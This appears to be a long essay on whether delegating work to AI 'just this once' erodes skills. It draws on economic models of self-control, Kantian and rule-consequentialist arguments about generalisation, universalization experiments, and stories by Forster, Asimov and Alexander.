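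Ainslie and Monterosso compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Here the parties are the same person at different times. Each time, the person would like to take the easy option as an exception, but knows that they may later treat the lapse as a precedent.

Ainslie and Monterosso support the idea with a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel appears and tells her that from tomorrow she is certain to smoke a pack a day. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette. Suppose the angel tells her instead that after today she will never smoke again. She still has little reason to refuse, because one cigarette is nearly harmless. Today's cigarette matters only if her future smoking is in doubt, and they conclude that it matters as a precedent.

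Likewise, if the analyst were certain to write every later report herself, she could delegate this one and lose almost nothing. When she tells herself "just this once," she assumes what the second angel promised, but she can't be certain of it. Ainslie and Monterosso concede that controlled experiments probably cannot test their account of the will, so it rests on how well it explains cases like these.

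If a person already knew her own character, she would learn nothing new from a lapse, so it would be odd for the lapse to set a precedent. Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that people are unsure how strong their will is and cannot clearly remember how strong a past temptation felt, but do remember what they did and judge their willpower by it.

Suppose the analyst can either delegate a report at once or start writing it herself. If she starts, she will either finish or give up halfway and delegate the rest. Finishing is worth 7 to her, giving up halfway 4.5 and delegating at once 4, but in the moment, temptation makes delegating at once feel worth 5. She will start if she expects to finish, because 7 is more than 5, but not if she expects to give up, because 4.5 is less than 5. If she is unsure, she will start only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that she is the kind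 of person who finishes.

Suppose she puts that chance at 30%, starts writing and gives up. In the simplest version of the model, only weak-willed people give up, so if she remembers the lapse, she concludes that she is weak-willed. Next month she delegates at once and gets 4, when even half an attempt would have given her 4.5. The prospect of this loss gives a weak-willed person a reason to finish today's report. It is also why people can keep a personal rule, a policy for a whole class of similar choices, that nobody enforces.

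If Bénabou and Tirole are right, the second premise of the excuse is incomplete, because delegating one report may leave the analyst's skill intact and still make her less willing to attempt the next one. The effect depends on whether she remembers the lapse and how she explains it. If she delegated because she was ill, she learns little about her willpower. But people remember their successes better than their failures and readily find excuses afterwards. Delegating to AI may be especially easy to forget, since the report goes out under her name either way.

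In this model, a person whose parents or employer make her resist temptation learns nothing about her own will, so she may not trust herself to resist once the outside control ends. This complicates the lesson of the chess study, in which students learned more when the tutor limited their access to help. They may have become better at chess without getting better at limiting the help themselves.

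Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether people keep personal rules to protect their confidence. Kirby and Guastello's experiment supports only a related claim, that people resist temptation more when they see today's choice as a sign of how they will choose later.

### How AI adds to the temptation

These explanations apply to cake and cigarettes as much as to AI. Fudenberg and Levine's model deals more specifically with how AI makes a quick result more likely and therefore harder to turn down.

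In the model, a junior researcher starts with low skill. In each period he chooses between a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields nothing now but more in the next period. G is what the long project's payoff is worth to him today. He can become skilled by the next period if he works alone, but he stays at low skill if he uses AI. Once skilled, he succeeds at every project and gains nothing from using AI.

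He also bears a self-control cost, the effort of resisting an option that pays off at once. Each option is worth

expected payoff now − self-control parameter × (best expected payoff available now − this option's expected payoff now)² + expected later payoff

Suppose that at low skill he succeeds with probability 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI, that G is 1.5 and that the self-control parameter is 1. The options are then worth the following to him in the current period:

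| Option at low skill | AI does not exist | AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project, alone | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.56 |

Without AI, the most tempting thing he can do is a short project with an expected payoff of 0.4. Resisting it takes 0.4², or 0.16, off the value of the long project, leaving 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44, so he narrowly prefers the long project. When AI arrives, the most tempting option has an expected payoff of 0.8. If he still works alone, resisting that option takes 0.8², or 0.64, off the long project, and its value drops to −0.04. The short project also loses value because he knows AI would do it better, but it loses only 0.16, leaving 0.24. He now chooses the short project when he works alone, so AI has changed his choice even though he doesn't use it.

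Whether he does use it depends on his patience. With AI, he gets 0.80 in every period and never becomes skilled. Without it, he gets 0.24 now and 1 in every later period, because a skilled researcher does best with short projects at these settings. Refusing AI therefore costs him 0.56 today and gains him 0.20 in each period after that. Economists measure patience here with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to the next period compared with this one. If G stays at 1.5, the later gains outweigh the cost when the discount factor is above

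(0.80 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.74

He uses AI if his discount factor is below 0.74 and works alone if it is above. How patient he must be to work alone depends on the length of a period. If each period is a year, most people planning a career would probably be patient enough to refuse AI. If it is a month, a discount factor of 0.74 would mean valuing something a year away at less than 3% of its worth today, and hardly anyone is that impatient. The cutoff also rises as AI improves, reaching about 0.94 if AI succeeds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8.

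Fudenberg and Levine identify four effects, and two of them appear in this example. "Discouragement" occurs below the cutoff, where the researcher would have done a long project alone but now does a short one with AI. "Reversal" occurs above the cutoff, where he does a short project alone instead of a long one. He still becomes skilled in that case, but the AI leaves him 0.20 worse off in the first period even though he never uses it.

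Using AI can leave him worse off too. With a discount factor between about 0.64 and 0.74, he chooses AI because it is his best option, but he would be better off if AI did not exist. This cannot happen to someone with no self-control cost, who can always ignore a tool he doesn't want.

In the effect called "blowing off", the researcher keeps the long project but has AI do it, so he gets the result without the learning. To others, he may look as ambitious as ever. Blowing off happens when temptation is easier to resist. With a self-control parameter of 0.25 and everything else the same, he gives long projects to AI whenever his discount factor is below about 0.74.

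In the last effect, "encouragement", AI instead leads the researcher to gain skill but leaves him worse off. Suppose G and the self-control parameter are both 5, so that long projects are very valuable but temptation is very hard to resist. Without AI, the researcher prefers to stay at low skill, where his short projects often fail and so hardly tempt him away from long ones. He gets 1.2 in each period. If he became skilled, quick success would be certain and resisting it would no longer be worthwhile, so he would settle for short projects worth 1. With AI, quick success is tempting at low skill too, and the most he can get there falls to 0.8. If his discount factor is above about 0.86, he therefore learns to work alone and gets 1 in each later period, less than the 1.2 he got without AI.

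Nobody has tested these effects, and some of them depend on particular assumptions. The reversal happens because the model squares the self-control cost, so extra temptation most reduces the value of the option with no immediate reward. If the cost rose linearly, AI would lower the value of both unaided projects equally and their order would stay the same. The basic model also assumes that a person learns nothing while using AI and that a skilled person always does better without it. Fudenberg and Levine relax the first assumption in a more general version, where even a patient researcher may keep using AI if he learns nearly as much with it as alone.

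The model is useful for judging the "just this once" excuse because the researcher in it never has a reason to use AI just once. If he uses it today, he starts the next period with the same skill, options and temptations, so whatever made AI the best choice today makes it the best choice again.

### When an exception is harmless

Some uses of AI really are one-offs. If an analyst has a fever on the day a report is due, delegating it doesn't suggest that she lacks willpower or make the next report harder to write. If a client in Lisbon sends her a letter, she can have AI translate it, since she was never going to learn Portuguese. Refusing AI in such cases would mean giving up real benefits without preserving any skill.

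Personal rules can also become too rigid. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who fears discovering that she is weak may treat every small decision as a test of her will, even when holding out does her no good. They compare this to workaholics who cannot enjoy a day off. This rigidity is more likely when a person has little confidence in herself and when excuses are hard to check, because she cannot trust even a good excuse.

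Some people seem to know that they are too strict with themselves. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of participants chose a luxury, such as a massage, over cash of equal or higher value as their lottery prize. They said they would have spent the cash on something sensible, such as the rent. An analyst with a strict rule against AI might likewise send a report late, or stay up all night to finish it, when delegating that one draft would have done almost no harm to her skills.

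Philosophers have asked whether it is rational to keep a policy when one would now prefer to break it. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, so she has a policy of drinking only one glass. When the second glass is in front of her, she prefers to drink it, just this once. If being rational means doing what one ranks highest at the time, as people usually think, she should drink it.

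Bratman gives two reasons why she may rationally refuse. One is that her policy organises her life over many evenings, so it has a better claim to represent what she wants than her preference for this glass, which concerns only the next few minutes. The other is that she knows she will be sorry tomorrow if she drinks the second glass and glad if she doesn't, and people who make plans care how they will later see what they did. But Bratman also warns against "policy worship", and thinks that a present preference should normally override an earlier policy, except in special cases such as this one.

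The appeal to regret works less well for AI than for wine. The drinker will know by the end of the evening that she cannot work. The day after delegating a report, the analyst has a good report, a free hour and nothing to regret. If she loses skill, she may notice only years later, or never, so she cannot rely on expected regret to judge the habit.

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) is more sceptical of arguments for resisting temptation. Thoma gives the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break. After the first episode she prefers to watch another, and after the second she wishes she had stopped at one. If what is rational depends only on her preferences at the time, she ought to watch the second episode.

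The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid this conclusion by judging whole strategies instead of single acts. Two farmers who help each other with the harvest both do better than if each worked alone, so it can be rational for the second to keep his promise after the first has helped him. Thoma replies that each farmer wants the same things throughout, which gives a fixed standard for judging which strategy is best. The television watcher's preferences change, so the best strategy before the break is to stop after one episode, but after one episode it is to watch two.

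Thoma sees two possible responses to the puzzle. The first is to accept that resisting temptation is irrational, at least until somebody finds a better argument. The second, which Thoma favours, is to say that a person's preferences at a given moment may misrepresent what really matters to her. If what matters to her has stayed the same, she should resist simply because resisting serves it better, and the puzzle mostly disappears.

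On that view, the analyst should ask whether her reasons have changed or only her mood. On the afternoon of a deadline, saving an hour seems more valuable to her than it did a week earlier or will a week later, but that is no reason to drop her policy. If she has moved to a job where she will never write or check a claims report again, however, the skill is worth less to her, and keeping the policy would be the kind of worship Bratman warns against.

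### Would the reason hold next week?

Before delegating a task "just this once", the analyst can ask whether her reason would apply equally the next time the task comes up. "I'm short of time" would, because the report is always due at the end of a busy month. "The AI will do it faster" and "one report won't matter" would too. "The claims database was down until this morning" would not, unless the database often breaks down.

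If someone's reason for delegating a task to AI "just this once" would hold again, she is really deciding about every occasion to which it applies. She should then compare the twelve hours she would save in a year with the skill she would lose by going a year without practice. She may still choose to delegate, because if she doesn't need the skill, she has the same good reason to delegate every week and doesn't have to call it an exception.

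The analyst's answer will be more reliable if she looks at past months instead of predicting the next one. Khan and Dhar's magazine readers predicted their own choices badly, and she may be just as confident that next month will be quieter. She can check whether the same reason applied last month and the month before.

She should also count the exceptions. In March the database was down, in April she had a cold, and in May a colleague was on leave. None of these reasons is likely to hold the following month, so each passes the test, but she has still gone three months without writing a report. If some reason comes up nearly every month, she should expect one next month too.

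## How to ask "what if everyone did this?"

Suppose the analyst is two years from retirement. After considering all the reports she has left to write, she concludes that she won't need the skill again and decides to delegate them all. She is no longer telling herself "just this once", and the habit may well suit her. But if every analyst in the industry did the same, there might soon be nobody who could tell a sound claims report from one that only looks sound.

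The generalisation test is to judge an act by asking what would follow if everyone in similar circumstances did it. People often object to a habit this way, by asking "What if everyone did this?" The objection is puzzling, because not everyone will do it, and one person's choice will hardly affect what others do. The test therefore needs a defence as well as instructions.

### The steps of the test

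1. State the maxim, which is the general policy on which the person acts, including its purpose and circumstances. "I use AI" is too vague to test. "When a report is due and I am short of time, I have AI write the first draft, to save an hour" is specific enough.
2. Imagine that everyone in like circumstances acts on the same maxim.
3. Work out what follows, including whether the policy would still achieve its purpose.
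4. Ask what this shows about one person's act.

Even if it would be bad for everyone to do something, that alone doesn't make it wrong for one person to do it. The argument needs a further step, which people tend to skip, and most of the philosophical dispute is about what that step should be.

People often confuse "what if everyone did this?" with "what if I always did this?" The second question is about one person's series of choices, which the last section covered. The generalisation test brings in other people, and for a habit it covers the series too, since the policy that everyone is imagined to follow applies on many occasions. The analyst could give up writing reports for good and harm nobody if nine colleagues kept writing theirs. All ten could delegate a single report on the same busy Friday and lose almost no skill, but any one of them who delegated every report would get worse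 at writing them.

### Kant on neglected talents

The best-known version of this question comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*. Kant held that a person should act only on a maxim that he could also will to be a universal law. He wrote that people who break a duty do not want everybody to break it. They want the rule to stand, but they make an exception in their own favour or "just for this time only".

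A maxim can fail Kant's test in two ways. One is that nobody can even conceive of it as a universal law without contradiction. In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. His policy works only because other people don't follow it. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and he could not get the loan.

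The other kind of failure is closer to delegation. A man has a talent that would be useful if he worked at it, but he is comfortably off and prefers to enjoy himself. Kant admits that a world where everyone lived like this could exist, but he says the man cannot will it. As a rational being, the man necessarily wills that his faculties be developed, because they serve him "for all sorts of possible purposes".

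Kant's one-sentence argument needs filling in. People who pursue ends also want the means to them. They don't know what ends they will have in ten years, but developed abilities are useful for almost any of them. So they already want abilities, and they can't consistently also want a law under which nobody develops any. Elsewhere in the same text, Kant observes that parents have their children taught many things because they can't know what the children will later aim at. The analyst's new colleague, who can't yet know which skills a career in insurance will require, is in much the same position.

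This is a good argument against neglecting all of one's skills, because a person with no abilities could pursue hardly any goals. It is a much weaker argument for keeping any particular skill, because nobody can develop every talent. Someone who spends an evening writing claims reports can't spend it practising the piano.

The argument also assumes that people need human abilities to get what they want. In Kant's day a rich idler could hire skilled people, but if everyone were idle, there would be nobody to hire. AI weakens this objection to idleness, because if an AI system can supply the means to most ends, a person can perhaps will a world in which everyone lets a skill go and still get what he wants. A defender of Kant can answer that someone must still decide which ends are worth having and judge whether the AI's work serves them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether people must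 keep any other abilities.

Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, defend a duty of roughly this scope. Instead of universal laws, they use Kant's principle that people must always treat humanity, in themselves as well as in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity they mean the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They argue that losing an ability is not in itself a moral loss. Few people regret being unable to change a typewriter ribbon, and drivers with satellite navigation get around London without memorising its 25,000 streets, as the city's cab drivers must. But someone who hands over the work of examining her own values gives up part of her capacity to run her life. Writing a paper that argues for or against a serious conclusion exercises that capacity, so a student ought to write it herself.

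Kant thought duties of this kind leave some latitude, so Aylsworth and Castro need a way to tell when passing up one opportunity is a failure. They borrow the philosopher David Velleman's example of someone who swims twice a week to stay fit. This morning she is awake, the pool is open and she has nothing better to do, but she doesn't feel like going. If that is reason enough for her to stay at home, she was never committed to swimming. Their test is to ask "if not now, when?" Undergraduates seldom get another chance to have an expert criticise their reasoning about how to live, so they need a good reason to pass this one up. The analyst can draft a claims report every month, and drafting one does little to help her decide what to do with her life. The duty would apply to her more clearly if she began asking AI whether to change careers and simply did what it recommended.

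### Judging the imagined world by its results

Most people who ask "what if everyone did this?" mean that the results would be bad, not that there would be a contradiction, as the Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing pointed out in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?* (1953). Ewing considers a man who refuses to pay income tax because he would miss the money and the government would not. The man may be right about both, but nearly every taxpayer could make the same excuse, and if they all acted on it there would be no public services.

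Ewing argues that this is a reason against one person's refusal. If an excuse makes an act right for one person, it makes the act right for everyone the excuse applies to. It can't be right for all of them, because the result would be disastrous, so the excuse doesn't justify the one person's act either. This argument doesn't rule out an excuse that applies to few people. A man with ten children to support may have a good case for paying less tax, and a voter with a temperature of 104 may stay at home. By this standard too, "I'm busy" is a poor excuse for delegating and "I have a fever" is a fairly good one.

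The American philosopher M. G. Singer gave the argument its fullest statement in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). Singer's version runs roughly as follows:

1. If the consequences of everyone's doing something would be undesirable, then not everyone ought to do it.
2. What is right for one person must be right for any similar person in similar circumstances.
3. So nobody ought to do it without a special reason.

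The weak point is the claim "not everyone ought to do it". Suppose an insurance company would be in trouble if all ten of its analysts took the last week of June off. Then they shouldn't all go, but it doesn't follow that each of them should stay. They need a fair way to decide who goes. The second premise doesn't show that each should stay, because it requires only that the analysts have equal claims to the week off, and a rota or a lottery would respect those claims.

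The economist Roy Harrod had argued earlier, in *Utilitarianism revised* (1936), that some acts, done a million times, do far more than a million times the harm of one, so the results of a general practice deserve separate attention. A million lies may destroy people's trust in one another, even though a single lie barely affects it. Lost skill could work in the same way. If one analyst in a thousand forgets how to write a report, the industry may lose nothing, so we can't estimate the harm of all of them forgetting by multiplying the harm of one.

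The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers often class both Harrod and Singer as rule consequentialists. Its entry *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes this as the view that an act is wrong if the rules with the best consequences forbid it. Act consequentialists instead hold that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have done more good.

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, the philosopher Brad Hooker (2020) explains why both camps want people to make most decisions by rules. People often don't know what their options will lead to, and finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. Someone who walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy loses more time than the better bicycle could save. People also make mistakes and underestimate the harm they may do to others when they stand to gain. This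 last problem affects the analyst, who sees the hour she saves much more clearly than the training her new colleague misses.

Hooker's own theory ranks whole codes of rules by the results we could expect if about 90% of people in each new generation internalized them. The other 10% matter because a good code also has to work when some people ignore it. For example, a code that let everyone rely on colleagues to catch AI's mistakes would have to work even if some of those colleagues never checked.

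Comparing rules also allows for options between "everyone does it" and "nobody does it". For example, a rule could let most analysts delegate while a few get extra pay for keeping the skill. Rule consequentialists can prefer that rule to both extremes.

### What if everyone became a doctor?

Taken literally, the test makes it wrong to become a doctor, because if everyone did, there would be no farmers and people would starve. Ewing discusses the opposite case, in which nobody farms. That would be a disaster, but it doesn't oblige anyone to become a farmer.

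Singer answers that the argument is inconclusive when it would be disastrous for everyone to do something and also disastrous for no one to do it. We would starve if everyone practised medicine and suffer badly if nobody did, so the argument can't settle whether a particular person should. This avoids the conclusion that practising medicine is wrong, but it leaves open how many doctors there should be and who should train.

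The psychologists Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) suggest in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that people really ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do something. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and society survives because few people want to. On this reading, the result depends on how many people want to do it.

That answer works better for the dentist than for the analyst. People's tastes in careers differ widely, but nearly everyone with a report due would like to save an hour. If everyone felt free to delegate a tedious task, most people probably would, though some would keep practising, like the plant operators in Bainbridge's paper who switched to manual control at night.

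Ewing limits the test to acts that meet certain conditions. The act must do good when many people perform it, and more good as more people join in. The good each extra person adds must be too small to outweigh the trouble to that person. Taking part must be some hardship, since otherwise nobody is unfairly avoiding a burden. Finally, the purpose must be impossible to achieve without people who have no greater obligation to take part than the person in question and would find it no easier.

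Keeping up a specialist skill often doesn't meet these conditions. Once enough people can write claims reports unaided, more of them add little. Some people may also enjoy the work or be employed to keep up the skill. In that case, Ewing's version of the test gives an ordinary analyst no duty to practise. The conditions fit better when there is no such group and enough people will stay skilled only if everybody practises for a few hours.

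### How narrowly to describe the act

The test can also fail at the first step, because any act would pass if its maxim were described in enough detail. The analyst could describe hers as "I delegate reports about motor claims in Leeds on rainy Thursdays". Hardly anyone will ever be in those circumstances, so nothing bad would happen if everyone acted on it.

One reply is that this is not her maxim, because she would delegate just as readily on a dry Tuesday. She can find her real maxim by changing one detail at a time and leaving out any that don't affect whether she would delegate. Singer would add that she could make the same argument for Wednesdays, Fridays and every other arbitrary set of details, and that together these arguments would excuse everything.

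Ewing recommends asking the question about the largest class of acts that share all the ethically important features of the case. To judge a lie that saves someone from a murderer, we should imagine everyone lying to murderers, which would do no obvious harm, rather than everyone lying whenever it suited them. In the analyst's case, it matters whether she already has the skill, whether anyone will check the draft and who relies on the report. Ewing admits that people can disagree about which features matter, and he discusses for several pages a Liberal voter who gets different answers depending on whether he considers all voters, all Liberals or only the Liberals in his constituency.

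David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that if we describe an act with every feature that affects its results, asking "what if everyone did this?" gives the same answer as judging the single act by its consequences. Suppose 600 of an industry's 1,000 claims analysts can work unaided, and the industry needs 150 who can, to check AI drafts and train recruits. An analyst who lets her skill go now is giving it up *while far more than 150 others keep it*. If everyone in exactly those circumstances did the same, people would stop giving it up before the number fell too low. The general policy is harmless only because each act under it is harmless, so asking about everyone adds nothing to judging the single act.

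Critics replied that the two questions can still have different answers when results depend on several people acting together. Suppose a company needs two analysts to rebuild its figures independently, and both have lost the skill. Practising alone would do no good, so each can truly say that her not practising makes no difference. If they ask "what if we both practised?", they can see an option that neither would find by considering only her own act.

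Lyons's argument also depends on everyone knowing how many others can still work unaided. Real analysts don't know this, and hundreds may make the same decision in the same year. They could all believe that plenty of others are keeping the skill and find out later that they were wrong. A policy that people can follow can't depend on facts they have no way of knowing, and without those facts, the question "what if everyone did this?" matters again.

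### When one person makes no difference

*Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* describes Molly, who supports a candidate, Stephen, but would rather spend election day doing something else. Her vote won't change the result, so she seems to do best by staying at home. But if enough of Stephen's other supporters reason the same way, he may lose. Many people feel that this counts against her staying at home, but it is hard to explain why, since her own absence changes nothing.

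The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that consequentialists can explain such cases without imagining that everyone does the same. Somewhere there must be an act that tips the balance, and a person who doesn't know whether hers is the one should count the risk. In the example of the 1,000 analysts, suppose that falling below 150 would cost the industry 200,000 hours of extra work, and that giving up the skill would save one analyst 100 hours over her career. If there is one chance in 1,000 that she will take the number below 150, then

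expected loss = 200,000 × 1/1,000 = 200 hours

This is twice what she saves, so she should keep the skill. But if she learns that 600 others have it and few are giving it up, the chance is practically zero, and so is the expected loss.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that the sum is not guaranteed to come out against the act. Nefsky also thinks that some harms have no exact tipping point. Perhaps no single analyst's loss of skill turns a well-checked industry into a badly checked one, just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. In later work, Nefsky argued that a person can *help* to prevent a harm without making the difference, so long as the harm might happen because too few people act. This gives the analyst a reason to practise while the skill is at risk, but not when it is clearly safe.

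Ewing thinks most people would appeal to fairness. It is unfair to accept others' sacrifices for a common purpose while making none, even when one more contribution would achieve nothing. An analyst who delegates everything and relies on her colleagues to catch the mistakes is taking advantage of them, even if no mistake gets through. But this argument applies only when there is a common burden. If her colleagues are paid to check reports and she is paid to do something else, she doesn't owe it to them to stay in practice.

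The imagined world can also be a bad guide when other people act differently in the real one. Ewing says that nobody has to contribute to a project that needs many people if there is no prospect of others joining. Hooker discusses the opposite danger, doing too little, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Ten people have fallen from a ship, and ten people on deck could each throw one lifejacket. If everyone did so, one each would be enough. But if the other nine do nothing, someone who throws one lifejacket and stops has plainly done too little. Hooker answers that the best code would also include a rule about preventing disasters, which would require more of her.

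Both situations could arise as people lose skills to AI. If a profession needs hundreds of practitioners to train its recruits, one analyst who keeps practising after the rest have stopped may achieve little. But if one skilled reader is enough to catch a team's bad reports, practice matters most for the last person who has the skill.

### When people actually reason this way

Levine and colleagues tested whether ordinary people use the generalisation test. They focused on what they call threshold problems, in which an act does no harm if a few people do it but great harm if many do. One person's act therefore looks harmless when judged by its own results, so people who condemn it must have a reason other than those results.

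In the first study, 130 people read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and marked which reasons why each act was wrong they found convincing. For threshold problems such as overfishing, 77% of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", while only 20% accepted that the act had harmed someone and 32% that it was unfair. For acts such as hitting a person, harm was the more popular explanation, at 90%.

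The main experiment described 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of summer. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use it. In one version, none of the other 19 is interested. In the second, they would all like to use it but have decided not to for the sake of the fish. John knows in both versions that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it would have the same effect. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when the others weren't interested, and only 44% did when they were.

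A further experiment with 250 people was designed to rule out the possibility that participants thought the other 19 were following an unwritten rule. In every version, the others avoided the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and only the danger to the fish varied. When widespread use of the hook would have wiped out the fish, 51% found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when it would have done no damage.

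Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

probability of judging the act acceptable = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

U(n) is how well things go for the group if all n interested people act, and U(0) is how well they go if nobody does. The further U(n) falls below U(0), the less likely people are to accept the act. τ sets how strongly they respond to that loss, and β sets how ready they are to accept acts in general.

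Participants also considered everyone's losses, not just John's. In one version, John owned a tour boat and would profit from using a new engine oil even if the fish died. When the fishermen had no interest in the oil, 71% of participants still accepted his using it, compared with 42% when the fishermen were interested. This is evidence against one reading of Kant, in which the problem with everyone adopting a policy is that it would defeat the purpose of the person acting on it.

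Not everyone reasons like this. In the fourth study, 350 people each judged several versions of the fishing story with different numbers of interested people. Of these participants, 55% always found John's act acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where enough people were interested to endanger the fish. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker form of the pattern. Of the 180 who judged two such stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 objected only when many others were interested, and 11 did the reverse.

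The researchers excluded many adults for failing questions about the story, including half of those in the fourth study, so the percentages describe people who read carefully and accepted some artificial premises. The experiments show how people judge but can't establish whether they judge well. They do suggest that a manager who asks "what if everyone did this?" will persuade some colleagues but fail to persuade many others, because those colleagues see nothing wrong with an act that has no bad results.

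### Three maxims about AI

**"I have AI format my references, to save time."** If everyone did this, hardly anybody would remember how to format a bibliography. That would matter very little, because the rules are written down, a person could learn them in an afternoon, and no other ability depends on them. Almost nobody needs to keep the skill, so the maxim passes. But having AI *find* the references, without anyone looking them up, is a different and much worse maxim. Aylsworth and Castro mention a graduate student who submitted a bibliography from ChatGPT that included several publications that do not exist.

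**"I have AI write my first drafts whenever I am busy."** Most people with reports to write are busy most of the time, so if everyone followed this policy, AI would write most first drafts, and only people with quiet jobs would get regular practice. Whether that is a problem depends on how many people the industry needs who can work unaided. Here are four policies for the 1,000 analysts, of whom 150 must be able to do so. All the numbers are invented.

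| If every analyst followed this policy | Analysts who keep the skill | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Write every report | 1,000 | Yes |
| Delegate when busy (1 in 10 is rarely busy) | 100 | No |
| Delegate, unless employed to keep the skill (200 are) | 200 | Yes |
| Delegate, because enough others will keep the skill | 0 | No |

Delegating when busy would also pass if the threshold were 80 instead of 150, or if AI became so reliable that nobody needed to work unaided. But the maxim doesn't distinguish between people who already have the skill and people who don't. That could matter more than the exact threshold, because today's beginners will have to be the experienced analysts in twenty years. The maxim is easier to defend if it applies only to people who can already do the work and still do it regularly.

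The last two policies in the table look the same to an analyst who delegates and expects others to keep the skill. But the last one, like Kant's false promise, works only if other people don't follow it. If everyone delegates on the assumption that enough others won't, nobody keeps the skill. Everyone can follow the policy with 200 specialists, because it includes the people on whom the rest depend. Similarly, most of us can do without medical training because other people have jobs as doctors, but we would be foolish to do without it just hoping that somebody had studied.

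So a division of labour can pass this test even where universal delegation fails, provided that some people really are keeping the skill. An analyst who relies on this should be able to name them. They must also get enough unaided work to stay good at it, and train successors.

The maxim **"AI does all my analysis, and nobody checks it"** hardly needs the generalisation test, because a single unchecked analysis can do harm on its own, for example by leading an insurer to refuse valid claims. If everyone followed the maxim, there would also be nobody in a position to notice the mistakes. If AI got 1 report in 100 seriously wrong and the industry produced 10,000 a year, about 100 would be seriously wrong, and no one would know which they were, or even that there were any.

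The problem is mainly the second half of the maxim. If specialists checked a random 5% of the reports, they would find about five of the bad ones each year. The other 95 would stay in circulation, but five might be enough to show that something was wrong and, if the mistakes had a common cause, to find it. "AI does all my analysis, and a team that can do it unaided checks a sample" could therefore be acceptable for routine reports, but it would be too lax where a single mistake could kill someone.

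Even unchecked analysis could eventually become acceptable. People rightly don't check a calculator's long division, but they trust calculators because they were once able to compare the answers with their own. Trusting an AI system's analysis in the same way would require similar evidence, and people who can do the analysis themselves would have to collect it. The maxim can therefore pass only after a period in which enough of those people did not follow it.

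## What a world that always relied on AI would lose

Long before anyone built an AI system, writers imagined a world in which machines do all the analysis and nobody checks it. Three of their stories are particularly useful for judging such a world because the people in each lose something different.

### Three stories

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Engineers still tend it, but each has mastered only part of the instructions, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music starts to jar and the bathwater to smell, people complain to the committee in charge of repairs and then get used to the faults. Eventually the repair system breaks down too, the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

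In Isaac Asimov's story "The Feeling of Power" (1958), computers work well and have done all the arithmetic for so long that people have forgotten anyone ever did it without them. Aub, a technician who tinkers with ancient computers as a hobby, has worked out how to multiply on paper. When he says that nine times seven is sixty-three, a congressman has to check the answer on a pocket computer.

Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring" (2012) describes an earring whose advice is always better than what its wearer would have decided alone. At first the advice concerns important choices, but over the years it extends to what to eat and finally to how to move single muscles. Wearers lead unusually successful lives, but by the time they die, the parts of their brains used for reasoning have wasted away.

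In Forster's story, the system breaks and nobody can repair it or manage without it. In Asimov's, people can't multiply, so they would not notice if their computers began to get sums wrong. Alexander removes both problems by making the advice infallible, which leaves only the question of whether an ability matters if nobody ever needs it.

These worries call for different evidence. If the AI system that writes an insurer's claims reports has run for ten years without an outage, there is good reason to worry less about failure. But the reports could still have been wrong every day, and somebody has to work through some of the claims independently to find out. Even if every report has been right, neither the uptime record nor the checks can show whether the analysts have lost anything worth having.

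The wasted brains are fictional. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI might erode basic cognitive abilities less than particular skills.

### Is it a loss if nobody needs the ability?

There is a strong case that losing a skill people no longer use is not in itself a harm. Most people alive today can't light a fire with sticks, navigate by the stars or spin wool, and hardly anyone thinks they should spend their evenings learning. If lacking any skill were a harm, everyone would already be badly deprived. Keeping a skill also takes time that an analyst could spend with her children or learning something else.

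People who like using an ability can keep using it. Chess computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and people still play chess. So an ability disappears mainly among people who never wanted it for its own sake.

Readers' unease about the earring may also come from the other two worries. Nobody has met an adviser who was never wrong, so it is hard to imagine one properly. A reader who thinks "but what if it made a mistake?" has stopped considering the case in the story.

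*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this view with an economic model in which workers learn by doing the tasks firms have not automated. Firms ignore the effect of automation on what their workers learn, so over a middle range of technology prices they automate too much. But when technology becomes cheap enough, even a planner who takes all the learning into account would automate everything and let workers stop learning. The planner cares only about what people consume, so the model can't show that skill has no other value. It does show that the end of learning isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

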